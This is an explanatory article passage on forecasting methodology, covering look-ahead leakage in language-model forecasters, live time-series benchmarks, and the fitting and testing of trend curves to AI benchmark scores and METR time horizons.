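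Some of the language models' drop in performance may not be due to leakage. A model's training data describes the world shortly before its cutoff better than the world a year later, which makes events near the cutoff easier to forecast. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

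Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one that has no leaked information about the test period. They tested these methods on two copies of a model, trained on news-style documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes. The methods found a drop at the right date in the copy that had seen the outcomes and no significant drop in the other.

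On current questions, the only significant drop at a model's own cutoff was for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over earlier models' archived real-time forecasts fell by 0.078 in mean squared error in December 2025. Compared with other companies' models, its drop was only 0.034 and not significant. The tests could have missed leakage in the other models, because the comparisons between companies could reliably detect only drops of at least 0.05 to 0.11.

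Telling a language model to ignore what happened after the origin fails because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before it, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Hiding company names removes only some of the cues. Web searches can also leak later information. In *Backtesting with LLMs*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes its own methods and explains that a search limited to earlier dates can still return articles that someone updated later. The company instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question when it poses the question, and later tests its forecasters on this fixed collection.

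### Testing after the cutoff

The most direct remedy is to test only on data from after the training cutoff. Meyer and colleagues recommend starting the test after the latest cutoff among the models being compared, which also rules out indirect leakage. If three models have cutoffs in March, June and October, the test can begin in November. By the end of the following April it will have only six monthly outcomes, too few to choose between models with similar errors. The evaluator also has to trust the published cutoffs and check that the developers have not since updated the models on newer data.

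Even when the test data come from after the cutoff, researchers can still make choices after seeing the results. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares forecasts of the carbon emissions from electricity in nine Nordic price zones. Its main test data are newer than the models, but the researchers produced the forecasts after the outcomes were known. They had registered their plan in advance, which limits such choices. They also keep a separate log of 96-hour forecasts, each issued by a program a few hours after midnight, before most of the outcomes have occurred.

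A live benchmark makes the deadline stricter. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform where participants receive the latest data for a set of energy series and must upload forecasts before the next observation arrives. The platform rejects late entries, scores the forecasts when the outcomes are known and starts another round. It also archives every data vintage. An auction fixes day-ahead electricity prices the day before delivery, so the deadline for forecasting them must come before the auction result, not just before delivery.

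Live evaluation prevents leakage but leaves the usual problem of small samples. The confidence intervals in *TS-Arena* come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they measure how much a model's rating depends on that order, but not how much it might have differed in other weeks. Rankings also depend on the choice of series. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another continually updated benchmark, reports errors for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5, Toto-1.0 and Moirai-2.0 on ten series, and four of these five models had the lowest error on at least two series each. *Impermanent* (2026) tests models live on software development activity, so its rankings may not hold for electricity or sales.

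Live tests also can't show how a model would have handled the financial crisis of 2008. Testing that requires dated vintages like those in the stock-return study, each used only for forecasts after its own cutoff. These are expensive to train and usually much smaller than the best current models. Gao and colleagues mention a dated language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word fragments from texts selected by date. Even dated vintages would involve some hindsight, because the designs of Chronos and TimesFM did not exist in 2008 and their developers knew which kinds of network had worked well in the years after.

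## AI benchmark scores: choosing a trend from few observations

Forecasters of AI progress often fit a trend to the scores of successive language models on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. To forecast the best score available at a given date, they need only the models that set a new record. On an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, 13 models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. Several curves fit so few points about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

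### Six ways to forecast a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The direct methods fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from that input to the benchmark score. The others first fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of ability, and then a sigmoid from ability to the score.

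One measure of ability is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. This expanding window has three origins. The table shows root mean squared errors for scores between 0 and 1.

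| Measure of ability | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses release date and Elo, because almost all leading models have an Elo rating but many lack some of the benchmark scores.

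These errors come from few forecasts, because the test scored only record-setting models. In the published data, the three test blocks contain 16 new records by release date, not counting ties. Eight models set them, and two of these, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, set half. One benchmark had no new record. If all 16 forecasts count equally, a single forecast that was exact under one method and 19 percentage points off under the other would explain the whole gap between 0.082 and 0.095. The two columns are even harder to compare, because a record for a given amount of computation may not be a record for a given date.

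The test also covered much shorter forecast horizons than the real task. Its forecasts reached at most about four months ahead, while the published forecasts ran about two years ahead, from February 2025 to early 2027.

### Whether later votes let the future in

Pimpale and colleagues recalculated the principal component at each origin from the data available by then, leaving out the benchmark they were predicting. They do not describe doing the same for Elo. They list one Elo rating per model, and the same list includes models from September 2024. The test for early 2024 therefore probably used ratings for 2023 models that were based partly on later votes.

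Much of this leak would cancel out. If later votes lowered every rating by 30 points, the line from date to Elo would fall by 30 and the sigmoid would shift by the same amount, leaving the forecast unchanged. Only uneven changes would affect the forecast, for example if users began asking harder questions and some models' ratings fell more than others. Later votes also make the ratings less noisy than they were at the time, which probably helps the Elo methods a little.

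The principal component still outperformed Elo, so its lead is unlikely to come from this leak. Elo's advantage over the direct release-date method is less certain. Using the ratings as they stood at each origin would resolve the question.

The benchmark scores involve hindsight too. MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, came out in June 2024, after two of the three origins, so nobody could have fitted a trend to its scores at those two origins.

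### A forecast that came due

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks of practical work. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs, Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. Epoch AI later published the best scores as of the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

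| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend was 6 points too high on the first benchmark and 16 points too low on the second. It was far too low on RE-Bench, but that forecast assumed a simple setup around the model, whereas the first two assumed the best available setup. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than forecast because their data came mostly from before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

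Their uncertainty was also very large. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside the interval, but so would almost any other plausible date. Their central date for a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 93.9% in April. These forecasts all have one origin, so their results can't establish whether the method is generally too cautious.

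### Four curves through METR's data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a language model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

METR estimates it from about 230 tasks, mostly in software, with the formula

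p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the time horizon and β a number that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a model succeeds on 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, which means exponential growth.

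*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed the results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It assigns each language model an ability and each task a difficulty, and models the growth of average ability over time with one of four curves. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the quadratic curve to faster growth. The power law can represent either, but when fitted to the data it tended towards faster growth. The saturating curve levels off. The table shows the mean date at which each curve reaches each of two time horizons.

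| Curve | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The four leave-one-out log scores differ by at most about six points in total, which would be less than 0.003 per model-task pair even with only ten language models and 228 tasks.

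### What the held-out data test

Leave-one-out scores are a poor way to choose between these curves, even apart from their tendency to overstate forecast accuracy. If the evaluator removes one result, the same language model's results on the other tasks still largely determine its estimated ability, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction of the removed result.

For example, suppose those other results give the model's ability a standard error of 0.2, and models typically lie 0.5 above or below the curve. The estimate then gives the other results a weight of 1/0.2² = 25 and the curve a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. If two curves differ by 0.3 at the model's release date, the two ability estimates differ by only 0.3 × 4/29 = 0.04. On the analysis's scale, this changes a predicted success rate by at most one percentage point. The test measures interpolation, because it fills a gap among results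 from a model whose ability is already known.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests how well different formulas predict success on unfamiliar tasks. It divides 79 groups of similar tasks into five folds and leaves out each fold in turn. The best formulas predicted better than METR's, mainly for language models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fit does not use release dates, so the comparison does not test any growth curve.

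To test the curves, the evaluator has to leave out all language models released after the forecast origin. With an origin in December 2024, for example, the evaluator would fit each curve to the models released by then and forecast the results of those released in 2025. No later results would be available to correct the ability estimates, so the full difference between the curves would affect their scores. All the results of one model should be scored jointly because they depend on the same ability, and scoring them separately could make the 228 results look like that many separate tests of the trend.

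The evaluator would also have to re-estimate the task difficulties at each origin, because the reanalysis estimates them partly from later models. METR's own method avoids this problem by fitting each language model separately. But METR sometimes revises its estimates, so the evaluator should keep dated copies of them. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%.

A rolling-origin test would have few origins here. METR's data up to November 2025 contain 15 record-setting models. If the first eight are needed to fit a curve, seven forecasts of the next record remain. If two curves were equally good, one would still beat the other on at least six of the seven forecasts about one time in eight. If each forecast covers the next four records, only four origins remain, and all four test blocks contain the twelfth model.

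### A sigmoid that fitted better

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of those 15 models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. Growth along the sigmoid was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that.

Both errors are measured on the data used for fitting, which favours the sigmoid because it has three parameters and the exponential has two. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR minimises squared error in its logarithm. Missing a time horizon of 160 minutes by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 12 minutes instead of 4 adds only 64, although it is a much larger error on a log scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is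 unfair and present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to be judged by later data.

Those data now count heavily against it. A sigmoid grows fastest at half its ceiling, so it can't double after that point. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a time horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The 95% intervals are wide (2.7 to 10.4 hours and 8.5 to 55.1 hours), so these two figures alone don't rule out a smaller increase.

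In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about eight times that of Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier.

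The exponential curve did much better. The reanalysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would take the time horizon from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025 to about 35 hours by November 2026. Curves with accelerating growth would give a higher figure, but the outcome is too imprecise to choose between them and the exponential. METR considers it common for estimates to be off by a factor of two in either direction, and dropping the publicly available tasks lowered one model's time horizon from 12 hours to 7.

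The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### A small rolling test

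Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the 13 models that have set records on the index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table compares a straight line with a quadratic curve in a rolling-origin test, with both fitted by least squares to the records available at each origin.

| Origin | Records fitted | Date forecast | Straight line | Quadratic | Outcome |
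|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 152.5 | 162.5 |
| December 2025 | 9 | June 2026 | 160.7 | 158.6 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | 13 | November 2026 | 167.9 | 169.6 | 174 |

In August 2025, the quadratic's squared error on the fitted data was 29% lower than the line's, but the quadratic's forecast was ten points too low. Much like the sigmoid, it had extrapolated a few months of slower progress into a plateau. By September 2026 the quadratic curved upwards instead, and its forecast came closer to the score that Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported for Claude Fable 5.2.

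The line did better twice and the quadratic once, which is no basis for choosing between them. The first two forecasts share an outcome, and they use scores from September 2026, which may differ from those available at the time. Starting the trend in September 2024 also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in August 2025 had less evidence that reasoning models had changed the growth rate.

The last straight-line forecast is less exposed to look-ahead leakage, because Epoch AI calculated it from data downloaded on 1 September. The outcome was at the upper edge of the forecast's 90% interval of about 164 to 174. This single result is weak evidence that growth is accelerating, because outcomes land above even a correct 90% interval one time in twenty.

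With so few origins, a forecaster should keep several curves and report the range of dates they give. Weighting the curves by their past scores would add little, because a single new record could reverse the weights. Publishing dated forecasts from each curve would at least provide a clean test when the next records arrive.
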